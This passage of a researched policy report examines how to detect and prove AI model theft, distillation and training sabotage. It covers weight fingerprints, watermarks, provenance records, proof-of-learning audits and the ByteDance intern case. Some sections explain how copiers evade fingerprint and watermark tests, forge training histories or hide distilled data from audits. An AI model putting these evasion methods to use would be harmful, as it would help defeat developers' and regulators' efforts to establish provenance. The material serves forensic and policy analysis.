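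The investigator pairs each unit in A's model with the most similar unit in B's, then checks whether the pairs appear in the same order in both. If a layer had only five units, they could come in 120 different orders, so an independent model would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching A's order. The chance of all 32 layers matching by luck would be 1 in 120³², or about 1 in 10⁶⁶. The real test allows for imperfect matches, but this is roughly why its p-values can be so small.

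Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama and whose histories are public. These models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2, but its p-value against Llama 2 was still below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The tests also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, came from Llama 2.

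Zhu and colleagues tested whether two honest developers who train on the same public data would produce weights similar enough to look copied. They trained two models of identical design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and ran four tests at each of four points during training. One of the sixteen p-values was 0.027, which would wrongly suggest descent at the common 5% threshold, but one such result in sixteen is unsurprising. An investigator can avoid such false matches by requiring a far smaller p-value, which real copies do produce. *Transformers Are Born Biased* extends the check and finds that the fingerprints of separately started models don't converge even when the models train on identical data in identical order.

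A thief who knows about the test can shuffle the units to evade it. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares two connected parts of each layer, which a thief would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. Its results behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs, though they are not exact p-values. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers with versions retrained from scratch. It also works on models of different designs, so in principle somebody could apply it to Pangu and Qwen.

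Neither test shows who copied whom, or whether both models descend legitimately from a third. Llama3-V and MiniCPM were both built on Meta's Llama 3, so they would probably have failed a test of independence even if the students had done nothing wrong. An investigator would have to subtract the common ancestor and compare what each team had changed. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that separate fine-tuning runs change a model in almost unrelated directions. Closely matching changes would therefore suggest copying.

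Yampolskiy argues in *Unownability of AI* that it is difficult, if not impossible, to establish ownership of a model beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a thief could alter a stolen model until nobody could identify it. The Llemma result counts against this, at least for ordinary further training. But he is right that proving ownership takes more than a fingerprint, because a tiny p-value can show that two models share an origin but not which company had the right to use the original.

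The main practical limit on these tests is that they require access to B's weights. If B sells its model's answers and keeps the weights on its own servers, A can't run the tests unless a court or regulator obtains the weights, perhaps from a sealed sample taken when B released the model.

### Comparing the answers

A can still send questions to B's model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) present a test that requires no other access to it. They send the same short, random prompts to both models and count how often both answers begin with the same token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost every model would complete the same way.

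Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the investigator needs a baseline to interpret the count. Control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of B's model, provide it. The null hypothesis is that B's model agrees with A's no more than it agrees with a control. The investigator has to reject this hypothesis for every control, using stricter thresholds to account for the number of comparisons.

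Suppose B's model agrees with A's on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts, while the closest control agrees with B's on 900. A gap of 300 would almost never arise by chance, so the test would indicate that B's model descends from A's.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from a public library. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the derived models (its recall), and 90–95% of its positive results were correct (its precision). They got about the same accuracy with 500 prompts by choosing the most revealing ones.

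Precision fell slightly as the number of prompts increased. With few prompts, the test detects only strong similarities, which usually come from descent, but with more prompts it also detects weaker similarities between models that were trained on similar data or do the same specialised job. These similarities are real, so collecting more answers won't remove them.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one group of models and below 10% on a more varied group. An accuser who compared two medical models against general-purpose controls could easily mistake shared medical training for copying.

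There are other reasons to be careful with the headline figures. In the more varied group, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others, and precision would normally be lower where derived models are rare. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin.

### Watermarks that survive training

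A provider that expects distillation can watermark its model's answers. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether such a watermark leaves traces in a student model trained on those answers.

In the scheme they mainly used, a secret key and the two preceding tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list", and the model is then more likely to choose its next token from that list. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. About 25% of the tokens in ordinary text are green, and the share is higher in watermarked text.

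If B trains on A's watermarked answers, its model picks up a slight preference for the same tokens. Under the null hypothesis that B did not train on them, about a quarter of the tokens should still be green, or about 2,500 out of 10,000 suitable tokens. A count of 2,700 or more would occur by chance only a few times in a million, so it would be strong evidence that B trained on A's answers.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, varying the share that came from a watermarked teacher. They scored 225,000 tokens when they had the student's weights and 600,000 when they only had its answers, which took roughly 10,000 queries. The results also depended on whether A had a record of the answers B had collected:

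| What A has | Share of B's fine-tuning data from A | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's weights and a record of what B collected | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| B's answers and that record | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| B's weights only | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| B's answers only | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

A distiller using thousands of false accounts would leave A without a reliable record, so the last two rows are more realistic. Even in those cases, the test works if a tenth of B's fine-tuning data came from A.

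The calculation is easy to get wrong. A has to ignore repeated token sequences and any green tokens that B's model might be copying from A's watermarked prompts. When the researchers skipped the second precaution, a student model that had never been trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. A court that saw only this number would find the case against an innocent developer overwhelming. With both precautions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from an innocent model.

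The experiments covered fine-tuning on watermarked data, but such data might be a tiny part of a large developer's total training. A provider can't watermark answers it has already sold. If Scott Bessent's remark about American watermarks in Chinese models referred to a test like this one, outsiders would need to know when the watermarking started and how his officials calculated their result.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint in the model before release, as in *KinGuard* (2026). The developer trains the model further on a special set of texts. Later it gives a suspect model the first half of each text and measures how well that model completes it. This could reveal a copy of the weights. A model distilled from the original's outputs would be less likely to carry the fingerprint, since the distiller has no reason to ask the original about those texts.

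### Better tests and better evasion

Research in 2026 has made tests of descent more sensitive and reduced the computation they need. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples only a small part of a published model's weights, so a laptop can test a typical model in about two minutes. The tool combines four kinds of evidence and can report that the result is inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, so they deliberately let the tool miss some copies to avoid accusing innocent developers.

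The trial used 15 models whose makers had documented their parentage. The tool identified the correct parent in all 13 related cases and found no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is encouraging, but 107 is a small number. Even if those comparisons were independent, a tool that wrongly flagged 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

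The tool can also analyse a merged model, made by averaging the weights of several others. In one case it recovered the proportions to within 0.011 of the published values. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses how to find every ancestor. Its method picks out a candidate that is suspiciously similar to the suspect model, sets it aside and tests the rest again until none stands out. It guarantees a chosen probability of finding all the relatives, provided the test's statistical assumptions hold.

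Other methods look for relationships that a direct comparison of weights can miss. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how two models' attention behaves. On coding and mathematics versions of a small Qwen model, it gave similarity scores of 0.947 to 0.987, while a direct comparison of weights gave 0.668 to 0.839. At the 0.8 cut-off used in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, the direct comparison would have missed at least one of these relatives.

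Evasion has improved as well. Thieves can rearrange a model without changing its answers, or train it further so that its answers change. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that such attacks have defeated fingerprints once considered robust. They suggest combining several unrelated measurements, so that a thief has to defeat all of them. If a simple comparison finds little similarity but a measure that survives rearrangement finds a lot, the mismatch is a reason to suspect tampering.

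So a suspect model that passes these tests may still be a copy. But disguising a copy takes time and computing power, and changing it enough to escape every test may take nearly as much of both as training a new model. If Firm B, which saved twelve months by copying, spent three months disguising the copy, its head start would shrink to nine months.

### Why distillation is harder to prove

If B copies A's weights, its model contains billions of numbers that nobody else would arrive at by chance. But B can distil A's model without using those weights, by training a model that starts from its own random numbers. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test of weights can detect distillation. The best weight test could in theory find Pangu independent of Qwen even if Pangu had learned from Qwen's answers.

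Investigators then have to rely on the student's behaviour, which has several possible explanations. Developers train on much of the same public text, which now includes many answers that users have copied from Claude or ChatGPT. B's model could therefore learn phrases typical of Claude even if B never sent Claude a query.

The same problem arises when a model misnames itself, as Kimi K3 did when it called itself Claude. The wrong name is evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's text, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot collected that text from Claude directly or found it on public websites. A correct name also proves little, because a careful distiller would remove the teacher's name from the training data.

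Distillation can also happen in a chain, as when Firm C distils a model that B had distilled from A's. C's model may resemble A's even though C never had an account with A and knew nothing about B's conduct. A watermark might not help much. Sander and colleagues found that the traces in a student's ordinary output are hard to detect, so a model trained on that output would probably contain even fainter ones. If A did find a trace, it would still have to determine whether C had taken the answers directly from A's model.

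The Tsinghua Bamboo Slips provided stronger behavioural evidence. Llama3-V made the same mistakes as MiniCPM when reading the slips, and shared training data could not explain this because the slip data had never been public. But a model distilled from MiniCPM might have learned the same mistakes from its answers, so only a comparison of the weights could show whether the Llama3-V team had copied the model itself.

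### How many of the accused would be innocent?

Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, five of which are copies. The test catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other models. On average, it will correctly flag 4.5 models and wrongly flag about two of the 195 that aren't copies. About 30% of the flagged models will therefore be false positives, even though the test clears 99% of the models that aren't copies.

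The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Test and population | Copies flagged | Innocent models flagged | Share of accused who are innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 copies among 200, 1% wrongly flagged | 4.5 | 1.95 | 30% |
| 5 copies among 200, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 50 copies among 200, 1% wrongly flagged | 45 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 5 copies among 200, two separate tests must agree | 4.05 | 0.02 | 0.5% |

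In the third row, the regulator tests only models it already has reason to suspect, so a quarter of them are copies. That higher share is one advantage of starting from a provider's logs or a whistle-blower instead of testing every model on the market. The last row assumes that each test has the original error rates and that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two tests based on answers could easily be wrong about the same model, because similar training data would cause errors in both. A weight test and a watermark test would be a better combination if the regulator had access to both.

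Testing each model against many possible parents makes the problem worse. Bin Adil and Aamir's database contains 37 reference models. Checking all 200 suspects against each of them would take 7,400 comparisons. A 1% error rate per comparison would produce about 74 false matches, so the regulator would need a much stricter threshold.

Copied weights give such tiny p-values that a regulator could require a p-value below one in a billion and still catch nearly all copies, unless the thief had disguised the model well. Most of the remaining mistakes would be about whether the two models only shared an ancestor or whether the copying was permitted, and a stricter threshold can't fix those. With distillation, a threshold that strict would miss many real cases, so the regulator would have to either miss more cases or make more false accusations.

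A 30% error rate might be tolerable if a flag only led the regulator to ask for a company's training records. It would be much too high for banning sales, or even for publishing the company's name.

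## Proving that a model was developed independently

Instead of testing models for signs of copying, a regulator could require every developer to show a provenance record before selling a model or bidding for government work. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, as with the certificates in *Anastasiou*. The diamond trade has worked roughly this way since 2003.

### The Kimberley Process

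Rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling diamonds. A buyer can't easily tell who mined a rough stone, so refusing the rebels' diamonds required paperwork. The South African government called a meeting in Kimberley in May 2000, and governments agreed on a certification scheme after 30 months of negotiation, according to IMPACT (2018), a Canadian campaign group.

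Each government in the Kimberley Process certifies that its country's rough diamond exports are free of conflict. AWDC's *The Kimberley Process* explains that the stones must travel in sealed, tamper-resistant containers, and that participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another. Kimberley Process' *Information for Business* lists 60 participants, representing 86 countries and over 99% of the trade. A country outside the scheme therefore has very few customers for its rough diamonds.

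The scheme's first expulsion shows how this can work. In 2004 inspectors found that the Republic of Congo was exporting "approximately 100 times" its estimated production of diamonds, JCK reported. Nearly all the diamonds had apparently come from neighbouring countries. The inspectors did not have to trace individual stones, because the Congolese government could not explain the total. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up*, 43 countries accounting for 98% of the world's diamond trade then announced an embargo.

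The embargo did not stop countries outside the scheme from trading with each other. Global Witness (2005), a campaign group that had helped to create the scheme, found Lebanese customs records of $156 million in rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. But the Republic of Congo eventually tightened its controls and was readmitted, so exclusion seems to have had some effect.

The Kimberley Process has done worse when a government was responsible for the abuses. It defines conflict diamonds as those that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. In 2008 the Zimbabwean army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed around 200 miners. Diamonds mined under the army's control did not count as conflict diamonds, and the Kimberley Process later authorised two companies to export from Marange. Global Witness left the scheme in December 2011, complaining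 that it also let traders mix dirty diamonds with clean ones.

Changing the definition requires consensus, and attempts failed in 2019, 2022 and 2025. According to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, in 2025 Western countries wanted the definition to include violence by state forces, but many African producers thought this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. The president of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, asked again for a decision when delegates met in New Delhi on 30 November 2026. An AI rule that needed every government's consent could have a similar gap, covering theft by companies but not by intelligence agencies.

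Inspection is also weak. Global Witness noted in *Kimberley Process gets some teeth* (2004) that a special mission needs the consent of the country it visits. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, the scheme's civil society observer, complained in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that many visits had become "tick-box" exercises.

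### What a provenance record would contain

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers usually made general claims about their training data that nobody could verify. A useful provenance record would need at least four parts, each of which helps with a different kind of wrongdoing:

- A data list gives the source of every file and a hash that identifies it. Investigators could search it for another model's answers.
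- Saved checkpoints are copies of the weights at regular intervals during training. They help to show whether the developer started from random numbers or from somebody else's model.
- A code history shows who changed the training software, when and how. It is the best place to look for stolen methods.
- Computing logs show which chips ran which job and for how long. They could reveal a training run that exceeded a legal limit.

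Developers already keep much of the training record for their own use, since checkpoints let them resume training after a fault. But most have no way to prove that they did not write it afterwards. They could deposit hashes of the files with an outside body as training proceeds. A firm falsely claiming independent development would then have to start forging its record months before anyone accused it.

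### Re-running part of the training

A verifier could in theory repeat the whole training run to see whether it produces the same model, but this would take as much compute as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes repeating only a few segments of the run, each from one checkpoint to the next.

Jia and colleagues wanted to help a model's owner win a dispute with a thief. A thief who takes only the final weights does not have the earlier checkpoints from training. The researchers argued that fabricating those checkpoints by working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as training. The checkpoints could therefore show which of two related models came first, which the fingerprint tests do not.

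Other researchers then found ways to forge such histories. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added defences and set themselves a harder task, which was to establish what data a developer had used. Their procedure works like this:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes with a random number to make a "seed". The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
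2. The developer trains the model, saving checkpoints along the way, and gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints.
3. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that the starting weights match it. Changing one character of the data would produce a completely different seed, so the developer can't choose convenient starting weights.
4. For each segment, the verifier takes a small sample of the data and measures how well the model predicts it. A model is usually best at predicting text just after training on it, so a checkpoint that shows no such improvement is suspicious.
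5. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains it on the data for the next segment and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

The two results in the last step never match exactly, because chips introduce tiny random differences. The verifier divides the gap between the results by the average distance the weights moved in the two versions of the segment. If the weights moved 100 units each time and finished 3 units apart, the error is 3%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold based on honest repeats of the same training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that more than one checkpoint could pass such a test, so a pass is good evidence but not a mathematical proof.

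Suppose B has stolen A's weights and wants to pass them off as its own. B could train a small model honestly for a while and then switch to A's weights, but the switch would appear as a sudden jump between checkpoints. B could hide the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, but these would fail the fourth step because no training had produced them. Choi and colleagues simulated both tricks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and their tests detected both.

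Undeclared data is harder to catch. The fourth step can't reveal it, since the verifier doesn't know what text to test. In the experiments, adding 5% undeclared computer code to one segment produced a visible spike in how far the weights had moved, and re-running the segment confirmed the discrepancy. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

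The tests in the third and fourth steps added about 1.3% to the computation used in training when the verifier sampled 1% of the data. That figure excludes re-running parts of the training. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, re-running ten of the segments between them would add about 1% more. Choosing those ten at random would give a 65% chance of catching a developer who had cheated in 100 segments, but only a 5% chance if it had cheated in five.

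These results may not carry over to the largest models. Kimi K3 has more than 22,000 times as many weights as the model in the main experiments. The verifier also needs suitable hardware to repeat a segment. The defence in the third step doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers train their best models.

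### Whether the hardware could have produced the model

Computing-power accounting is a much cruder check. The verifier estimates how much computation the model needed and compares it with how much the developer's chips could have done. This is similar to comparing the Republic of Congo's exports with what its mines could produce.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need:

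6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip might manage 400 trillion operations a second in practice. At that rate, the job would take about 174,000 chip-days, or 87 days on 2,000 chips. If B declares that it ran 500 chips for 60 days, that is 30,000 chip-days, about a sixth of what the job would take.

B might have used chips it did not declare, perhaps smuggled ones. It might have trained on less data than it said, or started from A's weights. The regulator can't tell from the accounting which of these happened, but it has good reason to ask.

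A twofold shortfall in computation might just reflect good engineering. A skilled team may get twice as much work from each chip as a clumsy one, and many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation they need. A hundredfold shortfall would be very hard to explain honestly.

A thief with enough chips could also pass. If B really owned 2,000 chips, it could steal A's weights and log 87 days of other work as the training run. The accounting is more useful combined with re-running, because B would then also need convincing checkpoints. Producing those could require almost as much training as developing the model independently. If B had to present its record before selling the model, forging one would use up much of the time it hoped to save.

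### What these checks would miss

The checks described so far are best at detecting copied weights and do very little to detect stolen ideas. If a former employee gives B the training method that A spent years developing, B can start from random weights and use its own data and chips, and every checkpoint will be genuine. A company that used the files Linwei Ding took from Google would also have a training history with no sign of the theft.

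Computing-power accounting might even cast suspicion on the wrong company. An honest developer who had discovered a way to train with less computing power would appear to have too few chips, while a thief using A's ordinary method would look normal.

If B distilled A's model and listed the answers in its data as "synthetic examples", re-running the training would confirm that B used them but wouldn't show who wrote them. An investigator with B's data list could compare the answers with A's logs or check them for A's watermark. A match or a watermark would be much stronger evidence than a faint trace in the finished model, and this is the best argument for requiring a data list.

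B could respond by leaving the answers out of the list. Fine-tuning can work with very few examples, so the amount of missing data might be too small to notice. B could also use A's model to grade the attempts of B's model, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. B would then train its model on these grades through reinforcement learning, where the defence based on a seed fails.

### Clean-room development

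Trade secret law generally allows a company to use an idea it worked out for itself. Clean-room development can create evidence of this in advance. One group studies a rival's product and writes a description of what it does. Lawyers remove anything that reveals how it works. Engineers who have never seen the rival's secrets then build a new product from the description, and the company keeps dated notes of what the engineers received and did.

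Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to write software that made other manufacturers' computers compatible with the IBM PC. It also helped NEC in a copyright case that a federal court in California decided in 1989. Intel claimed that NEC had copied the microcode (low-level instructions) in Intel's chips. NEC had an engineer without access to Intel's code write a new version, and the judge took its similarity to Intel's as evidence that the chips' design had left programmers little choice in how to write the code.

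An AI developer could similarly keep people hired from a rival off work that overlaps with their old jobs, and record the experiments that led to each design choice. Honest research usually includes failed attempts, so a team whose records show that it went straight to A's unusual settings without trying any others would need to explain how it chose them.

A clean room is harder to maintain for an AI project than for a chip project. Researchers often change employers and can remember training methods. Many also use rivals' models to write code, so a strict clean room would have to block Claude as well as former Anthropic staff. Text from the internet would still contain some of Claude's answers, so a realistic standard would cover only the answers B deliberately collected.

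A clean room is also weaker evidence of independent development than it seems, because its notes cover only what the company wrote down, and a thief could pass on a secret in conversation. Courts can question the engineers under oath, but a foreign regulator often can't.

### Inspection without disclosing secrets

B has good reason to refuse inspection even if it is innocent. The data, code and checkpoints in a provenance record are among B's most valuable secrets, and Choi and colleagues assume the developer hands all of them to the verifier. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) likewise predicted that commercial concerns would make developers hesitate.

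One answer is for the developer to give the verifier only hashes of its training files at first. The verifier then chooses some segments of the training run, and the developer loads the matching files onto a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes and repeats the training for those segments. Ideally, the verifier would learn only the result. Choi and colleagues suggested such a cluster for future work but did not build one.

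Research on arms-control-style agreements for AI has looked at similar problems, but mostly to check limits on training, not to establish who owns a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. That may work for counting chips, but using greater access to check a model's origin would also expose more secrets.

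*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that researchers haven't yet examined many implementation questions in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty. Its inspection agency would have to take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets, and governments would also monitor one another with satellites and intercepted signals. Satellites may find an undeclared data centre, but they can't show what data a model was trained on.

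The parts of a possible system are at very different stages:

| Part | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| Hashes, checkpoints and code histories | Ordinary tools that developers already use |
| EU power to examine a model's source code | In force since August 2026 |
| Re-running segments of training | Researchers have tested it on small language models |
| Cryptographic proof of a whole training run | Impractically slow, according to Choi and colleagues in 2023 |
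| Secure cluster that rival states both trust | Design only |
| International agency with inspection rights | Draft treaty text |

A government could already require developers to keep records, and could ask a trusted domestic auditor to check some of them. But there is not yet a proven way for a Chinese company to satisfy American inspectors without showing them its secrets.

### Small developers, forgers and states that refuse

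A duty to keep records would be a minor expense for a company that spends $300 million on a model. A university group that fine-tunes a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars may have nobody to do the paperwork. It would also need the original developer's records, which it can't obtain. A sensible rule would apply in full only above a certain training cost and let smaller developers name the model they started from and document their own changes.

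Open developers could find the technical part easier. The research group EleutherAI published the checkpoints of its Pythia models and the exact order of their training data, so Choi and colleagues could test them without permission. The difficulty for such groups is paying for a formal audit.

Reversing the burden of proof also harms honest companies with poor records. In the earlier example, five of 200 models are copies. If 40 of the 195 honest developers can't produce an adequate record, a strict rule would exclude 40 independently developed models to stop at most five copies. A test that wrongly flags 1% of independently developed models would flag about two. A developer without an adequate record should therefore face a limited consequence, such as losing eligibility for government contracts, but the missing record should not count as proof of theft.

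**Forged records.** The Kimberley Process has warned traders about fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United Arab Emirates has since issued its first digital certificate with a code that lets the recipient confirm who issued it and when, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الإمارات تصدر أول شهادة رقمية فعلية لشحنة ماس خام ضمن عملية كيمبرلي*. The code makes a certificate harder to fake, but it can't show whether the official who issued it told the truth. Similarly, a hash can prove that nobody has changed a file since it was deposited, but not that its contents were true.

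Employees may be the best protection against a record that was false from the start, because forging months of training history would probably involve several of them. The EU already extends its whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

States that refuse inspection are a bigger obstacle. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China could likewise forbid its developers to show their records to foreigners, or it could certify their models itself, as each government does for diamonds. American buyers would then have to decide whether to trust a Chinese government certificate for a model that the American government says is stolen.

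Exclusion from the market would put some pressure on a state that refused, but less than it put on the Republic of Congo, which had to sell its diamonds abroad. Chinese developers have a large home market, and people can download an open model without a certificate. Exclusion can also backfire. The Central African Republic spent about a decade under a Kimberley ban, and the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition thinks embargoes there, without strong accompanying measures, fuelled smuggling and violence.

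A certificate would have most influence where buyers already question their suppliers, such as in government purchasing, banking and health care. A Chinese developer that wanted those customers could volunteer for an audit in a third country even if Beijing had not joined any scheme, provided Beijing let it take the records there.

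## Advantage gained by sabotaging a rival

A provenance record can show that Firm B trained its own model with its own data and chips, but not whether B also corrupted Firm A's training data or damaged A's data centre. If B did, its advantage is the time A lost to the sabotage, and deleting B's model would only destroy work that B did legitimately.

A rule against sabotage therefore has to start from how long the victim was delayed. This is usually easier to estimate than a thief's head start, because the victim has a schedule from before the damage and checkpoints showing how far training had got. But the victim also has a reason to blame the saboteur for delays that were the victim's own fault.

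### Compensation, help or a pause

Suppose A is due to release a model in month 12, and B a comparable one in month 15. B sabotages A's training run and delays it by six months. The possible remedies have different effects on the order of release:

| Situation | A releases | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sabotage | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| Sabotage and no remedy | Month 18 | Month 15 |
| B pays compensation | Month 18 | Month 15 |
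| B pays for chips that recover half of A's delay | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| B has to wait six months | Month 18 | Month 21 |

Compensation can cover a sabotaged developer's wasted computing time and lost sales, but the rival that sabotaged it still releases first. If the rival expects to gain more from releasing first than it will pay in damages, it may treat the damages as a business expense.

Helping A is the only remedy here that would get its model released sooner. A is unlikely to want the saboteur's engineers in its data centre, but B could pay a cloud company to give A extra computing power. This works only if A can use more chips, and it may not save much time if A has lost irreplaceable data or key staff.

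A six-month pause for B restores A's three-month lead, but A still loses six months. Customers wait until month 18 for the first of the two models, and an uninvolved Firm C that releases in month 16 overtakes both. A regulator could enforce a ban on sales fairly easily, but B could spend those six months improving its model in private. Preventing that would require inspections or the cooperation of B's chip and cloud suppliers.

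### What a state would owe

If a government carried out or directed sabotage that broke international law, Article 31 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility would require it to make full reparation for the injury it caused. Reparation can take the form of restitution, compensation and "satisfaction", which can mean an acknowledgement or an apology.

The standard comes from the *Factory at Chorzów* case of 1928, in which Germany claimed reparation from Poland for taking over a nitrate factory. The court held that reparation should, as far as possible, recreate the situation that would probably have existed without the wrongful act. In the example, A would have had its model in month 12, which is no longer possible. The saboteur could still pay to repair the data centre. It would also owe A any lost profits that A could prove, but proving them is difficult for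 a product that was never on sale.

Full reparation is also not designed to take away the wrongdoer's gain. If a state's sabotage earned its own AI industry $10 billion and caused provable losses of $1 billion, the state would owe $1 billion.

A forced pause doesn't fit easily into Article 31. The victim's government might justify it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful step that an injured state may take to make the wrongdoer meet its obligations. Countermeasures must be proportionate and end once the wrongdoer complies, so the pause could not continue as punishment after the saboteur had paid. But if its trade agreements allowed, a government could refuse to export chips to the saboteur for six months without relying on this doctrine.

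### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented dispute over sabotage of AI training took place inside one company. In August 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern on its advertising technology team. In November it told staff that he had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a research project's model training because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

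ByteDance reported the intern to his university and two industry integrity bodies, then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, as Chen reported in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. Company insiders quoted on 凤凰网's technology site said he had blamed another intern and complained to the police that he was being defamed.

ByteDance dismissed rumours that the incident had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reported the company's claim that the interference had not affected official projects or other business operations.

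The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the rest of ByteDance's claim, including its demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Tian says the sum equals his internship pay over three years plus some legal costs. If so, the court did not base it on how long the projects were delayed.

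In a podcast on 12 October 2026, Tian said another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He said he had therefore used a program written by GPT to stall or stop that intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He denied wanting the computing power for himself or touching anyone else's experiments. DoNews quotes him as saying that this was not "poisoning", but that he was sorry and accepted the damages.

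Several former colleagues replied in a document that describes a much longer campaign. They say he began interfering with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 chips, in March 2024 and later moved to Goku, a larger video project. By their account, the interference lasted until late July, and he took part in meetings held to find its cause. They also accuse him of passing off PixArt, an open-source image model, as the model his own project had trained when he gave it to colleagues to test.

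凤凰网 names three people who vouch for the document, while 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) puts the number at five. 凤凰网 confirmed that some of them had worked at ByteDance, which makes the document more credible but doesn't prove each allegation. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when 凤凰网 published its report.

Another Chinese case, described in *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), ended much more severely. In Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, an engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training data and models. Prosecutors said he was making room to run an acquaintance's model on his employer's machines, while Wang said he thought the files were no longer needed. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison but ordered only 204,000 yuan in compensation. A company sabotaging a rival would probably worry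 much more about its staff going to prison than about paying that much.

### The NeurIPS award

In December 2024, within weeks of the court accepting ByteDance's lawsuit, the AI conference NeurIPS gave one of its two main best paper awards to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (VAR). Tian was the first of its five authors. The paper describes a way to generate an image by predicting it at successively higher resolutions.

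An anonymous open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, asked the research community to reconsider the award and ByteDance to retract the paper. The letter accepted that the paper was technically sound but argued that honouring it would reward misconduct. It alleged that Tian had broken into company computing resources to advance VAR and sabotaged competing projects.

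In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*, Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024) said the committees had judged papers on scientific merit without separately considering authorship, in keeping with blind review. This describes how the committees chose the winners but does not answer the allegations. The NeurIPS press release (2024) also mentioned the conference's aim of upholding "the highest ethical standards", which the open letter used against NeurIPS. News reports in October 2026 still described the paper as a best paper winner.

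The dates weaken the case for withdrawing the award. The VAR paper was online in early April 2024, and NeurIPS submissions were due in May. ByteDance dated the tampering to June and July, too late to have helped produce the submitted paper. The former colleagues' dates would allow some overlap, but someone would need to show from computing logs that VAR used resources taken from other projects.

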